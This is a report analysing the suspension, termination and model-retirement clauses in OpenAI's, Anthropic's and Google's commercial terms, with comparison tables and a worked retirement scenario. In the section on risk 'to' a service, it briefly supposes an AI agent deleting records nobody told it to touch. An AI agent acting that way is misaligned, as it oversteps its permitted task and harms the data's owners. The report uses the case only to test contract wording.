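# Suspension, modification and termination rights in frontier AI providers' commercial terms

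## The contracts behind a business's access to an AI model

A business that builds on a frontier AI model, one of the most capable general-purpose systems on the market, usually has no copy of it. The business's software sends requests over the internet through an application programming interface (API) to servers that the provider owns or rents, which run the model and return answers. The provider charges for the usage. A coding assistant or claims-handling system built this way works only while the provider keeps answering its requests. The contract determines how long the provider must do so and when it may stop.

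Providers publish standard contracts for businesses and developers ("commercial terms"), separate from their terms for individual chatbot users. Most customers accept these commercial terms without signing anything. The May 2025 version of OpenAI's Services Agreement binds any customer who clicks "I agree", accepts an order form or starts using the services. Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service*, which cover business use of the Claude models, take effect when the customer first consents electronically or first accesses the services, whichever is earlier.

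### The documents and which one prevails

The customer accepts several documents. The main agreement covers payment, confidentiality, suspension, termination and liability. Service-specific terms add rules for particular products. OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), updated on 13 November, have sixteen headings, from the API to financial plugins. A usage policy lists what customers may not do with the models. Both companies make that policy part of the contract and extend it to the customer's own users, so a software firm can be in breach because of something a subscriber typed. Other documents cover personal data and the countries in which the service is available.

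The order form sets the price, the duration and any special conditions for one customer. OpenAI's definition (May 2025) covers both a document that the two sides sign and the web page where a customer buys the service.

A customer who depends on a particular model will also look for a service-level agreement (SLA), which promises a stated level of availability, and for the provider's published schedule of model retirements. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI names either document in the clause that lists the contract's parts. Anthropic's list allows for other documents that its terms incorporate. OpenAI warrants that its services will materially match its public documentation, and that warranty might, if read broadly, cover a retirement page. A customer who needs a firm promise on availability or retirement dates would do better to get it into the order form.

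This many documents are likely to conflict somewhere, so OpenAI ranks them. In May 2025 the order form came first, then the service-specific terms, then the main agreement, then the policies. This order is meant to let specific rules override general ones and negotiated terms override standard ones. However, OpenAI defines its "policies" to include the service-specific terms, which therefore rank both second and last. The November 2026 service terms also have their own conflict rule, under which they prevail over the Services Agreement or any "other agreement you have with us". Read literally, that rule would put a web page that OpenAI can revise above a contract that a customer negotiated. A customer with a signed order form would reply that the main agreement puts the order form first. That is probably the better reading, but the drafting does not rule out the other one.

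Anthropic's main terms do not fully rank which contract document prevails in a conflict, but its *Service Specific Terms* override the main terms for the services they cover. Both sides must sign a document to amend the terms, except when Anthropic publishes an update.

The ranking affects both notice periods and data retention. Anthropic's main terms require it to give thirty days' notice before ending a contract without a reason. However, the service-specific terms also cover optional programs that give approved customers access to restricted models or features. Anthropic may suspend or discontinue such a program "with notice, if any", as the program's own terms specify, so a customer could lose access to a restricted model without warning. The service-specific terms also let Anthropic designate "Covered Models", whose inputs and outputs it may retain for safety review even where it has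 promised a customer not to keep data.

### Suspending a customer, withdrawing a model, ending a contract

"Losing access" can mean three different things, and much confusion about these contracts comes from running them together.

Suspension stops or limits one customer's access while the contract stays in force. Providers usually suspend access because of a problem on the customer's side, such as an unpaid bill or a breach of the usage policy, and they restore it once the customer has resolved the problem.

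Termination ends the contract itself, but the model keeps running for other customers. Either side may have a right to terminate for cause (the other side has seriously broken the agreement) or for convenience (no reason needed).

When a provider withdraws a model, every customer loses access to it, regardless of their conduct, but their contracts continue. They can still use the provider's other models, and they still owe any spending they committed to unless a clause releases them. Normally, the provider announces the deprecation and keeps the model running until its retirement date. An emergency withdrawal shortens this process to hours or days.

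A contract binds two parties, so no single clause covers all of a provider's customers. A provider that switches a model off for everyone needs a right to do so in each customer's agreement, whether standard or negotiated. If an agreement doesn't give it that right, the provider can still switch the model off because it controls the servers, but it breaches that agreement.

A provider might need to act quickly because all its customers share the same hosted model. If outsiders discover a week after release that they can get round the safeguards against, say, help with cyberattacks, the weakness is present in every account. Suspending the customers who have already exploited it doesn't stop others from doing the same. A government can also require a provider to act. In June 2026, a US export-control directive led Anthropic to disable Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for every customer, three days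 after launch. A clause built around customer misconduct is poorly suited to such a case because the shutdown had nothing to do with any customer's conduct.

It helps to put the same questions to every clause:

1. What triggers it?
2. What does it let the provider stop?
3. What notice and what payment does it require?

Under the suspension clause in its terms dated 17 June 2025, Anthropic may suspend a customer's access to "any portion or all" of the services, which is wide enough to include a single model. One trigger is a reasonable belief that there is "a risk to or attack on any of the Services". Anthropic must make reasonable efforts to give written notice as soon as reasonably possible, and it accepts no liability for the consequences of suspension. On scope, notice and payment, the clause is about as favourable to the provider as it could be. However, the trigger refers to a risk *to*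 a service and may not cover a risk *from* one.

### Standard terms and negotiated agreements

Everything quoted so far comes from standard online terms, which customers must accept as written or decline, and which the provider can revise by posting a new version. Large customers often negotiate special conditions in an order form or a separate signed agreement. OpenAI's May 2025 text exempts order forms signed by both sides from later updates, except updates needed to comply with the law. It expressly excludes orders placed through an automated web page from this protection.

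Negotiated agreements are mostly confidential, so the customers with the most at stake in a sudden withdrawal are those whose rights are hardest to establish. When the business-software company ServiceNow made a three-year deal with OpenAI in January 2026, the companies did not disclose the contract terms (SiliconANGLE, 2026, *ServiceNow partners with OpenAI to develop and deploy enterprise-grade AI agents*). The Wall Street Journal had learned only that ServiceNow made a revenue commitment. Outsiders cannot tell whether ServiceNow is entitled to notice before a model is withdrawn or to compensation afterwards.

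Sales to the US government are a partial exception. Carahsoft, which resells software to public agencies, publishes the version of Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* that applied to federal buyers in mid-2025. This version lets Anthropic suspend the services only temporarily, and only because of a risk to them or an attack on them. The standard terms also allow suspension for a breach by the customer, a legal prohibition, a material rise in cost or the loss of a supplier. The government version's termination clause is stricter on the buyer in some ways. A standard customer gets thirty days to fix a breach, whereas a government buyer can lose the service immediately on notice, so far as federal law on contract disputes permits, and can lose it even because the reseller failed to pay Anthropic. But the government version omits Anthropic's right to terminate for convenience and its express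 right to terminate immediately when the law prohibits the service.

Anthropic also keeps the usage policy unchanged for the length of a government order, unless the buyer purchases more services or the law changes. If Anthropic removes a country from its supported list, the buyer normally has six months to move.

OpenAI has made comparable concessions in the government version of its Services Agreement, which the General Services Administration (the federal purchasing agency) approved on 30 April 2026. This version removes breach from the grounds for suspension and entitles the buyer to a pro rata refund if OpenAI discontinues a service the buyer has contracted for. Under an addendum, no material reduction in services takes effect for the government without its express consent, whereas a standard customer facing such a reduction has only the right to end the contract.

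These documents show that providers will alter the clauses. They are weaker evidence of what a bank or a hospital group could obtain, because OpenAI's addendum attributes the changes to terms that were "inconsistent with procurement laws and regulations". A private buyer cannot cite such laws and would have to rely on the size of its order.

### Which version is in force

Providers revise these texts often and old copies stay online, so an undated quotation can mislead. For example, OpenAI's *Business Terms*, in wording that OpenAI's archive dates to November 2023, allowed it to suspend or terminate "to prevent a security risk or other credible risk of harm or liability". That phrase does not limit the source of the risk, so a dangerous flaw in the model itself would seem to qualify. By May 2025 OpenAI had replaced it with a power to limit or suspend access where necessary to prevent or end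 a "Security Emergency", defined as "use of the Services by Customer or a Customer End User" that could reasonably lead to a security risk, credible harm, infringement or liability. This power is narrower, since it covers only danger from use by the customer or its end users and does not include termination.

The agreement in force is newer than the May 2025 PDF. OpenAI updated it on 1 December 2025, effective 1 January 2026, according to the header preserved by ConductAtlas (2026), an independent service that captures companies' terms and records changes. The PDF is still a fair guide to the current agreement, but not proof of its wording. ConductAtlas quotes one sentence from an August 2026 capture, on a customer's right to leave within five business days of a notice that OpenAI has materially reduced the service, and it matches the 2025 text word for word. ConductAtlas's machine-written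 summary also lists three grounds for suspension that correspond to the 2025 ones, but it paraphrases the last as preventing "harm", so it is unclear whether the narrow definition of Security Emergency survived. The government version of April 2026 keeps both that definition and the 2025 ranking of documents, so the January 2026 agreement probably does too.

Even the printed date does not reliably show when the text last changed. ConductAtlas (2026) logged changes to five sentences of OpenAI's agreement on 13 June 2026, but the August capture still carried the January date. The changes may be trivial, since two that the service logged in May concerned only formatting, and another of its pages records no change. Still, a careful citation needs both the printed date and the date of the copy.

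Anthropic's main terms have changed less. The text dated 17 June 2025 followed versions from January 2024 and 1 May 2024, and ConductAtlas found the June 2025 date still in place on 21 October 2026. The suspension clause in the May 2024 version, Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* (2024), differs from today's in little more than section numbers. ConductAtlas' *Unilateral Suspension Right* reproduces the clause as it stood on 11 May 2026, a month before Anthropic disabled Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The wording posted in November 2026 is the same, so Anthropic evidently saw no need to rewrite the clause after disabling the models.

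The changes have been in the service-specific terms. The version of 1 May 2025 had no sections on Covered Models or restricted-access programs; Anthropic added both later. Anthropic promises to email customers when it updates either the main agreement or the service-specific terms. A customer who instead checked only the main agreement's date would have missed both additions, which override that agreement.

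## Suspending a customer's access

OpenAI and Anthropic must normally give a customer thirty days to fix a breach before ending the contract over it, but they can suspend the customer's access the same day. During a suspension, a business whose product depends on the model is little better off than if its contract had ended, so the grounds for suspension deserve at least as much attention as the grounds for termination.

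### OpenAI's grounds

Section 8 of the May 2025 agreement first covers individual users. If an end user breaks the agreement or causes a Security Emergency, OpenAI may ask the customer to suspend or close that user's account, and may do so itself if the customer is slow to act. This works well for a company whose employees each have a ChatGPT login, but much less well for one that has built its own product on the API, because that product's users usually have accounts with the company, not OpenAI. To stop one of them, OpenAI would have to persuade the company to act or cut off the whole company's access.

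OpenAI may limit or suspend a customer's access in three cases: if the law requires it, if the customer violates the agreement or OpenAI's policies, or if suspension is necessary to prevent or end a Security Emergency.

Breach is the easiest ground to establish, since any violation is enough. As written, the terms allow suspension even if two employees share a login. By contrast, the November 2023 terms let OpenAI suspend access over its policies only for "repeated or material violations". The customer is responsible for its subscribers' violations as well as its own. xAI, which sells access to the Grok models, also holds business customers responsible for each end user of their products.

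OpenAI can widen this ground for suspension by rewriting its policies, because they form part of the contract. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), effective 20 November, prohibit customers from automating high-stakes actions in insurance, credit, employment and other sensitive areas without human review. OpenAI could therefore suspend an insurer whose system rejects claims without human review. The same version requires businesses to get approval before giving third parties direct access to OpenAI's models. A service that routes requests to several providers' models could have complied in October and been in breach by late November without changing anything.

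OpenAI's May 2025 agreement ties each customer to the policies in effect when the agreement took effect, when the customer placed its most recent order form or when it last renewed, whichever is latest. A customer that renewed in June 2026 therefore has one good argument, that the June policies still apply to it, at least until it starts using a newly added service. OpenAI would point to another section, hard to reconcile with this one, that lets it update the policies by posting them and treats continued use as acceptance.

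A "Security Emergency" includes any use that "could reasonably result in" harm, infringement or liability, even if the customer has broken no rule and the harm is not imminent. A chatbot that sometimes reproduces song lyrics could qualify because of the copyright risk.

This ground applies only if the suspension is necessary and the danger comes from use by this customer or its users. The second condition matters most when the fault lies in the model. On an ordinary reading, OpenAI would have to identify something that the customer or its users are doing. OpenAI could reply that any use of a sufficiently dangerous model could reasonably result in harm, so even blameless use counts. The wording allows that reading, but it fits poorly with the rest of the section, because OpenAI must help restore access once it verifies that the *customer* has resolved the problem, and no customer can repair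 a defect in OpenAI's model.

The 2023 terms avoided this difficulty because they let OpenAI suspend or terminate to prevent a credible risk of harm from any source. They also required OpenAI to make reasonable efforts to let the customer resolve the issue first. The 2025 text replaced that requirement with one to make reasonable efforts to tailor a suspension narrowly and to help restore access. The agreement in force since January 2026 probably keeps the 2025 wording.

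OpenAI may have kept something like the older power in its usage policies, where it reserves "all rights to withhold access" if it reasonably believes this is necessary to protect its service, its users "or anyone else". That sentence doesn't require the danger to come from the customer's conduct. It is less clear whether it adds anything to section 8. Reserving a right usually means keeping one that already exists, and a customer would say that section 8 lists the rights OpenAI has. The main agreement also overrides the policies if the two conflict. OpenAI could answer that there is no conflict, because section 8 doesn't describe its grounds as the only ones. The customer seems to have the stronger case, because a company that wanted a general power to cut off access for public safety would probably put it in the suspension clause, with the notice and restoration duties attached, rather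 than in the introduction to a list of prohibited uses.

Under a separate rule for late payment, OpenAI may suspend or terminate the services if fees are past due, and the duty to attempt notice in section 8 doesn't apply. In 2023 OpenAI had to give written notice of late payment before suspending. The current rule makes no express exception for disputed invoices, so a customer with a billing complaint would be wise to settle beforehand what happens to its access during the dispute. Under OpenAI's *Service credit terms*, an attempt to sell or transfer prepaid credits may also lead to immediate suspension of the account.

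OpenAI's November 2026 service terms give it even more discretion over GPTs, the custom versions of ChatGPT that a business can build. OpenAI can remove any GPT "at any time for any reason without notice". The API part of those terms has no equivalent clause, so a developer's position depends on section 8.

### Anthropic's grounds

Anthropic's section I.3 has a longer list, and much of it has nothing to do with what the customer has done. Anthropic may suspend if it reasonably believes or determines that:

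- there is "a risk to or attack on any ...";
- the customer or any of its users is using the services in violation of the sections on legal compliance, policies or prohibited uses;
- the law prohibits it from serving the customer, or serving the customer would materially increase the cost of providing the services.

It may also suspend if a vendor suspends or ends Anthropic's use of something that the customer's access depends on.

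Anthropic's ground for violations is narrower than OpenAI's in one respect, because it doesn't list breaking confidentiality promises, though that would still breach the contract. The sections it does list are broad, however. The one on policies brings in the usage policy, the list of supported regions and the service-specific terms. It also obliges customers to cooperate with reasonable requests for information, including requests to verify who they are and how they use the services. A company that ignored a questionnaire from Anthropic might therefore risk suspension even if its use of Claude was harmless. It could fairly object that, as the ground is worded, failing to answer isn't "using the Services" in violation of anything.

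The cost ground is unusual and loosely drafted. The terms set no threshold for a "material" increase and no baseline to measure it from, and they don't require the increase to come from outside Anthropic. Read broadly, the clause would let Anthropic suspend a customer that had become expensive to serve, for instance because its requests were unusually long. The cost ground appears in the same item as the prohibition by law, which suggests a narrower purpose. A customer could therefore argue that it covers only the cost of complying with new legal requirements. The text supports that argument only weakly, because a plain "or" joins the two grounds.

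The vendor ground depends only on the vendor's action, not on the vendor's reasons or Anthropic's belief. If a company that hosts Claude cut Anthropic off in a dispute over money, Anthropic could suspend its customers' access, even if the dispute was Anthropic's fault.

Any of these grounds allows Anthropic to suspend "any portion or all of the Services", and the terms don't require the suspension to be proportionate to the problem. As worded, they could allow Anthropic to cut a customer off from every product because of a risk to one. OpenAI must tailor a suspension narrowly, but only in a Security Emergency. For an ordinary breach, neither company promises to limit a suspension to part of the service.

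Non-payment again stands apart. Anthropic provides for it in the billing section, which mentions neither notice nor restoration.

### Does a risk "to" a service include danger from a model?

Suppose Anthropic learns that one of its models can give effective help with a serious crime, but no customer has broken any rule. The only ground for suspension in section I.3 that doesn't depend on a customer's conduct, a government's order, cost or a vendor is a risk to "any of the Services". Whether it applies depends on whether a risk "to" the Services includes a risk that the Services pose to others.

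On the ordinary reading, a risk to a service is something that might damage the service. The clause would then cover threats to Anthropic's systems, such as a break-in or a flood of malicious traffic, but not harm that a working model does to other people. The neighbouring words "attack on" support this reading because they also treat the service as the target. So does another part of the same document, where Anthropic asks customers to report a "denial of service or similar malicious attack that may negatively impact the Services". OpenAI's definition also makes a broader reading harder for Anthropic to defend, because it expressly includes harm to third parties and so shows that a provider can easily write this into its terms.

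On the wider reading, the model is part of the service, so tricking it into ignoring its safeguards can naturally be seen as an attack on the service, even if the servers keep running. Anthropic could also argue that a dangerous model threatens the service's future because it could lead to lawsuits, regulation and the loss of customers. The clause sets no minimum for the size or likelihood of the risk, and Anthropic needs only a reasonable belief that a risk exists.

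The first half of this argument is much stronger than the second. If outsiders are defeating a model's safeguards, "attack on any of the Services" is a fair description, and Anthropic could probably suspend customers who had no part in it. But if legal and commercial trouble counted as a risk to the service, Anthropic would hardly have needed separate grounds for legal prohibition and rising costs, and readers of contracts usually try to give every item on a list some effect. The hardest case for Anthropic is therefore a model that behaves dangerously in normal use, with no attacker involved, such as an agent (a model that carries out tasks with software tools) that deletes records nobody told it to touch. The risk is to the service if the records belong to Anthropic, but it is hard to see how the clause applies if they belong to a hospital.

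Courts often resolve a real ambiguity against whoever wrote the contract. Anthropic's terms try to prevent this by providing that neither side counts as the drafter. OpenAI's May 2025 agreement has no such provision, so a customer could argue that any real ambiguity in "Security Emergency" should be resolved against OpenAI. Anthropic's customers may not be able to make that argument about "risk to". The meaning of "risk to" also affects Anthropic's liability, because its exclusion of liability for suspensions applies only to those that fit its listed grounds.

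### Notice, duration and getting access back

The table compares the main suspension clauses, leaving aside late payment and suspensions that the law requires.

| Contract | Grounds | What the provider may stop | Notice beforehand | Restoring access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, November 2023 (archived) | Security risk or other credible risk of harm or liability; repeated or material policy violations | Access of the customer or any end user | Reasonable efforts to notify and to allow a fix first | No stated duty |
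| OpenAI, May 2025 | Any violation of the agreement or policies; Security Emergency | One user's account, or the customer's access; reasonable efforts to tailor narrowly in a Security Emergency | Reasonable efforts, except so far as it is reasonably necessary to act without notice | Reasonable efforts to help restore access promptly once the customer has resolved the problem |
| OpenAI, US government version, April 2026 | Security Emergency | As in May 2025 | As in May 2025 | As in May 2025, and suspension may last only as long as reasonably necessary |
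| Anthropic, standard terms dated June 2025 | Risk to or attack on a service; listed violations; material rise in cost; loss of a vendor | Any portion or all of the services | None required | Reasonable efforts to resume as soon as reasonably possible after the cause is cured, where curable |

Anthropic's suspension clause does not require it to warn the customer in advance. Anthropic promises reasonable efforts to give written notice, and to resume access, as soon as it reasonably can once the cause of the suspension has been cured. As worded, the timing could apply to both promises, which would entitle the customer to notice only after the problem was over. Anthropic is very unlikely to have intended that, and the more sensible reading is that the delay applies only to restoring access.

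Anthropic's wording on restoring access is in some ways better for customers than OpenAI's. Anthropic's duty to restore access arises when the cause "is cured", whoever cures it, so it also covers an attack that Anthropic has stopped or a vendor that has resumed service. OpenAI's duty arises only after OpenAI verifies that the customer has resolved the problem. That suits a breach such as a leaked access key that the customer has replaced, but it is unclear how it applies when the customer had nothing to fix. However, Anthropic's wording includes the qualifier "where curable", which could allow a permanent suspension.

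Neither company's standard terms set a maximum length for a suspension, which weakens the thirty-day period for fixing a breach. A provider that suspends access on the first day and never restores it gets most of the effect of termination without having to show that the breach was material. The customer can still end the contract if it has a right to do so. It could also argue that an open-ended suspension is itself a breach, although the terms set no date after which it becomes one.

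The US government got better terms, under which OpenAI may suspend access only for as long as reasonably necessary to deal with the cause and must keep performing the contract while a dispute is pending. The main text no longer lists violations as a ground for suspension, but an attached addendum still refers to "any suspension of the Services for a Customer violation" and sends it to the federal disputes process. An agency would say that the addendum regulates a power that no longer exists, while OpenAI might say that the reference shows the power survived.

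Google has taken a more gradual approach to breaches. Under the 2025 wording of the Google Cloud Platform terms, it first asked a customer to correct a violation of its acceptable use policy, and could suspend access if the customer hadn't done so within 24 hours. That gave the customer time to disable an abusive user before the whole company lost access. Google could suspend access immediately if the customer's use threatened its network or other customers, if it suspected unauthorised access, or if the law required it.

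A customer that thinks its suspension is a mistake can appeal to OpenAI through a link in the notification email or an online form. The contractual route is slower, because the May 2025 agreement requires the two sides to try to settle a dispute informally for 60 days before either can start arbitration. The agreement lets a party seek an urgent court order to stop misuse of the services or infringement of intellectual property, which helps OpenAI much more than a customer trying to regain access. Anthropic's waiting period is 45 days, but its terms leave both sides free to seek "equitable relief", which includes court orders to do or stop doing something. On paper, an Anthropic customer therefore has a better chance of getting a judge to restore its access quickly. It would still have to show that Anthropic had no reasonable belief that any of the listed grounds for suspension applied, and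 those grounds are broad.

### What has happened to individual customers

In April 2026 Anthropic suspended a company with more than 60 accounts, and later restored its access. The obvious ground for such a suspension is a violation of the usage policy. The clause applies when "any User" is in violation, so Anthropic could suspend all the accounts over one person's conduct. It would have needed only a reasonable belief that a violation had occurred, not proof. OpenAI's terms allow it to ask a customer to deal with a single account first but don't require it to, so it could also have suspended all the company's accounts at once.

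In early June 2025, Varun Mohan, chief executive of the AI coding software company Windsurf, said Anthropic had cut off nearly all of Windsurf's direct capacity for several Claude models with less than five days' notice, according to TechCrunch. OpenAI was reportedly about to buy Windsurf. Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, said it would be odd for Anthropic to sell Claude to OpenAI. He added that Anthropic was short of computing power and wanted to keep it for lasting partnerships.

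These reasons don't fit easily into the suspension clause. The May 2024 version, then in force, had essentially the same grounds as today's. Nobody had attacked the service, and Anthropic's public explanation didn't rest on a breach of its terms. A shortage of computing power might count as a rise in cost, but Kaplan's point was about which customers to favour. Ending the standard agreement without a reason would have required thirty days' notice.

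Anthropic may not have needed the clause. Its standard terms give customers permission to use the services, which it provides "as available", without promising any particular volume. A provider that lowers a customer's limit from a million requests to a thousand can argue that it has not suspended access, though the customer would reply that such a large cut amounts to a suspension. Windsurf may also have had a separate agreement on capacity, in which case we could infer little about its rights from the standard terms. Other businesses whose products need a certain volume of requests should have the order form guarantee that volume and specify how much notice the provider must give before reducing it.

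WIRED reported on 1 August 2025 that Anthropic had revoked OpenAI's access to Claude for breaching its terms. Anthropic said that OpenAI's technical staff had been using Anthropic's coding tools before the launch of GPT-5. OpenAI replied that testing other companies' systems was standard industry practice, and that it was disappointed because its own API remained open to Anthropic. Anthropic said it would continue to give OpenAI access for benchmarking and safety evaluations.

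The clause at issue was evidently the one that forbids customers from using Claude to build a rival product or train rival models. Section I.3 lists a breach of that clause as a ground for suspension, so Anthropic did not have to give OpenAI thirty days' notice or a chance to stop. Anthropic may also suspend any portion of the services, which is consistent with the outcome, since OpenAI was to keep access for some purposes.

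Whether OpenAI breached the clause depends on what its staff were doing. Using Claude to help write the code for a rival model looks like building a competing product. Running the same test questions through Claude and GPT-5 to compare the answers is not clearly a breach, although it comes closer to one if the developer uses the results to improve its own model. Anthropic's terms have no express exception for benchmarking, so Anthropic's promise of continued access was a concession it could presumably withdraw. OpenAI has since made its own policies more precise on this point. As of November 2026, they allow customers to use its models for evaluation and benchmarking, but not to produce training material or feedback for models intended as substitutes for OpenAI's.

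## Changing or retiring a model

Suspension clauses apply to one customer at a time, whereas changes to a model affect every customer who uses it. OpenAI's standard agreement covers such changes in four sentences, and Anthropic's main terms don't address them.

### OpenAI's right to update

Section 2.3 of the May 2025 agreement lets OpenAI "update the Services periodically". If an update materially reduces what the services can do, OpenAI must email the customer, who then has five business days to choose to end the agreement on thirty days' written notice.

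The clause doesn't mention models, so it is unclear how it applies when OpenAI removes one model and keeps dozens of others. OpenAI would probably call the removal an ordinary update that removes nothing important. The clause refers to the functionality of "the Services", a term that covers everything OpenAI makes available in a business account, and OpenAI recommends a newer replacement for nearly every model it retires. On that reading, OpenAI owes the customer no notice under section 2.3 and the exit right doesn't arise.

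A customer would reply that it bought what the old model could do for it. This argument is strongest for customers who have fine-tuned a model (trained it further on their own examples), because fine-tuned versions shut down along with the model they came from. GPT-4.1 shuts down on 14 January 2027, and from 6 January OpenAI's existing fine-tuning customers can no longer train new versions through its self-serve platform. A company that has spent months adapting GPT-4.1 to its own documents therefore can't simply repeat the work on the recommended replacement. For that company, the change looks like a material reduction, however capable the replacement is.

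Retiring a model is also arguably not an update, because updating a product normally means changing it, not ending it. The refund clause in the US government version gives this reading some support. It applies when OpenAI "discontinues Services that Customer has contracted for", which suggests that discontinuing is different from updating. If retirement isn't an update, section 2.3 gives OpenAI no express right to retire anything. OpenAI could reasonably respond that its definition of "Services" covers what it makes available for purchase or use, so the customer's right to use the services no longer extends to a model OpenAI has stopped offering.

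A tribunal would probably not require OpenAI to run every model until the last contract expires. The more sensible reading is that removing a model is an update, and that whether it materially reduces functionality depends on how well the replacement does the customer's work. That leaves much room for dispute, and five business days is a short time to argue it.

Even where the exit right applies, it isn't worth much. OpenAI doesn't have to send the notice before making the change. Fees are non-refundable unless the law or the agreement provides otherwise, and section 2.3 provides no refund. Any unpaid part of a minimum spend commitment falls due immediately on termination, unless the customer terminated "for cause". The agreement doesn't specify whether leaving under section 2.3 counts as "for cause", but it probably doesn't, since OpenAI is allowed to make the update.

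### Anthropic's missing clause

The November 2026 copy of Anthropic's main commercial terms has no clause on changing or discontinuing a model. The terms give customers "permission to use the Services" and define "Services" broadly enough to cover whatever Anthropic currently offers. Anthropic can retire a model mainly because it doesn't promise to keep any version of Claude available. It also disclaims any warranty that use of the services will be uninterrupted.

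To show that the provider must keep offering a model, a customer would have to find a promise to do so in the contract. The closest thing to one is the Model Pricing Page, which the terms incorporate, but a price list is not usually a promise to keep selling the items on it.

The lack of a general right to modify its services could hurt Anthropic if a signed order form promises a customer a particular model until a particular date. To withdraw the model earlier, Anthropic would have to rely on the suspension clause, whose grounds don't include wanting to free up computing capacity.

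Providers usually retire models because of limited capacity. Anthropic explains that the cost and complexity of keeping models available rise roughly in proportion to the number it serves. It has committed to preserving the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) of all its publicly released models, and hopes to make old ones available again. This matters to researchers but doesn't help a business whose software relies on a model that is no longer available.

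In practice, a public page of retirement dates, the beta terms, and the terms for restricted models take the place of the missing clause.

### Published notice periods

OpenAI's policy as of November 2026 sets minimum notice periods for models on its API. Generally available models get at least six months. Specialised variants (such as those for coding) and image generation models get at least three. Previews may get "much shorter notice, such as 2 weeks". These periods apply "unless safety or compliance concerns require a faster timeline". OpenAI doesn't define those concerns or set a minimum notice period when they arise.

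OpenAI gave exactly six months' notice of GPT-5's shutdown, from 11 June to 11 December 2026. But on 14 October it announced that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 would shut down on 14 January 2027, three months later. Neither model looks like a specialised variant, and the announcement on the deprecations page mentions no safety or compliance concern. On 30 October a developer complained on OpenAI's forum of a shutdown "without required notice", and the published wording seems to support the complaint.

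OpenAI also changes its notice policy. In the summer of 2026, *Deprecations* did not list image models among those with only three months' notice. The November version does, and on 10 November OpenAI gave three months' notice for one of them, gpt-image-2.

Anthropic promises less, with at least 60 days' notice before it retires a publicly released model, according to a copy of its *Model deprecations* from early December 2026. The document states no exception for safety or legal reasons, though it labels retirement dates "tentative". Claude Opus 4.5 got exactly 60 days' notice, from 23 November 2026 to 22 January 2027.

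In the autumn of 2024, Anthropic's *Model Deprecations* promised six months' notice before a model was retired, with a shorter period for the little-used Claude 1 family, and gave each new model a "Guaranteed Available Until" date at least a year after launch. By October 2025 the promised notice was 60 days. Customers who had built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet while the page still offered six months got 76 days, from 13 August to 28 October 2025, although Anthropic did keep the model running past its guaranteed date of June 2025. Anthropic has since replaced guaranteed dates with dates before which it does not expect to retire a model. For Claude Fable 5 that date is 9 June 2027, but the model was shut down in June 2026.

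A customer can enforce any of this only if the policy is part of the contract. An OpenAI customer can reasonably argue that it is, based on OpenAI's warranty about its public documentation. OpenAI's service terms also require customers to use the API in accordance with that documentation, so it would be awkward for OpenAI to argue that the documentation binds only customers. OpenAI could reply that the warranty covers how the services work, not how much warning it gives before ending one. But a page that gives a model's shutdown date as 11 December does describe how the service works, and a model that returns errors in July doesn't match that description.

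Anthropic's customers can't make that argument. Its terms contain no warranty about documentation, and they supersede "all other understandings", which would include an unlisted retirement page. The definition of "Services" includes documentation, but Anthropic supplies the Services "as is". The 60 days is therefore a statement of practice, not a contractual commitment. Doctrines outside the contract that protect people who rely on such statements might still help customers.

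Neither company's API policy protects people who use the models through a chat product. On 29 January 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that it would remove GPT-4o and several other models from ChatGPT on 13 February but leave the API unchanged. ChatGPT's business, enterprise and education customers kept GPT-4o inside their custom GPTs until 3 April, according to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*. Business and enterprise users of ChatGPT have the same Services Agreement as API developers, so the difference in how OpenAI treats the two groups comes entirely from its product policy.

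### Google's twelve months

Google has contractually promised its cloud customers a much longer notice period. In wording from August 2020, it agreed to notify customers at least 12 months before discontinuing any service. The negotiated agreements collected in Law Insider's *Common use of Discontinuance Clause in Contracts* extend this to any "associated material functionality" and raise it to 36 months for "Key" services. Google does not have to give this notice if it replaces what it discontinues with something materially similar. Its standard terms have also let it make changes needed to comply with the law, deal with a material security risk or avoid a substantial economic or technical burden, and have excluded services that are not yet generally available.

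The 12-month clause may not cover a single model, because a model may not be a "service". Google treats Gemini models as versions within a service and gives each its own schedule. Its list of model versions gave Gemini 2.5 Pro, released on 17 June 2025, a retirement date of "not before October 16, 2026". One of its voice models had a retirement date a year and a day after release. If the clause covered each model, Google would have had to announce the voice model's retirement almost as soon as it launched the model. It could have done so, since the list is public, but it appears to set the dates model by model. Google also applies the clause to Gemini products "only to listed features and services", and those listed include items such as subscriptions to a coding assistant.

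A customer could argue instead that a model is "material functionality" of the service that hosts it. This argument is quite persuasive if the customer uses nothing else on the platform. Google would then point to the exception for materially similar replacements, since it nearly always has a newer Gemini model to offer. Customers often find that a new model behaves differently on their own tasks, but "materially similar" is a loose test, so Google would probably win unless the replacement lacked a specific ability the old model had.

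The published dates can also be unclear. A developer asked in *Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite retirement date* why Google's cloud platform listed 20 October 2026 for a model that had no shutdown date on Google's separate developer API. Google described its listed dates for the developer API as the earliest possible ones, according to a note another user quoted in a discussion with mijoharas. Other companies' clouds have their own schedules, even for the same model.

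| Provider | Stated notice for a full release | Stated notice for a preview | Exceptions | Place in the contract |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (API) | Six months; three for specialised and image models | "Such as 2 weeks" | Safety or compliance concerns | Arguably covered by the documentation warranty |
| Anthropic | 60 days if publicly released | None stated separately | None stated | Not part of the listed documents |
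| Google (cloud) | A date for each model; 12 months for a "service" | At least two weeks on the developer API | For a service: similar replacement, law, security, heavy burden | The 12 months is a contract term, but may not cover one model |

### One retirement at two speeds

Suppose an insurer has built its claims system on GPT-5. Its order form runs to 31 December 2026 and commits it to spending $120,000, half of which it has paid by June. It has negotiated no special conditions, and the May 2025 wording applies.

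In the normal case, OpenAI emails the insurer on 11 June to say that GPT-5 will stop on 11 December. The insurer has six months to test a replacement and can spend the rest of its commitment on other models. If the email also counts as a notice under section 2.3, the insurer must decide by 18 June whether to leave. Leaving would make no sense, because thirty days' notice given on 18 June would end the agreement on 18 July, nearly five months before GPT-5 stops, and the remaining $60,000 would fall due at once.

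Now suppose OpenAI sends the same email on 11 June but switches GPT-5 off on the 12th. The position under section 2.3 barely changes, because the insurer loses the same functionality, only sooner, and the section doesn't require advance notice. The insurer still has until 18 June to choose. If it takes all that time, the agreement still runs to 18 July, by which time the insurer will have been without GPT-5 for five weeks.

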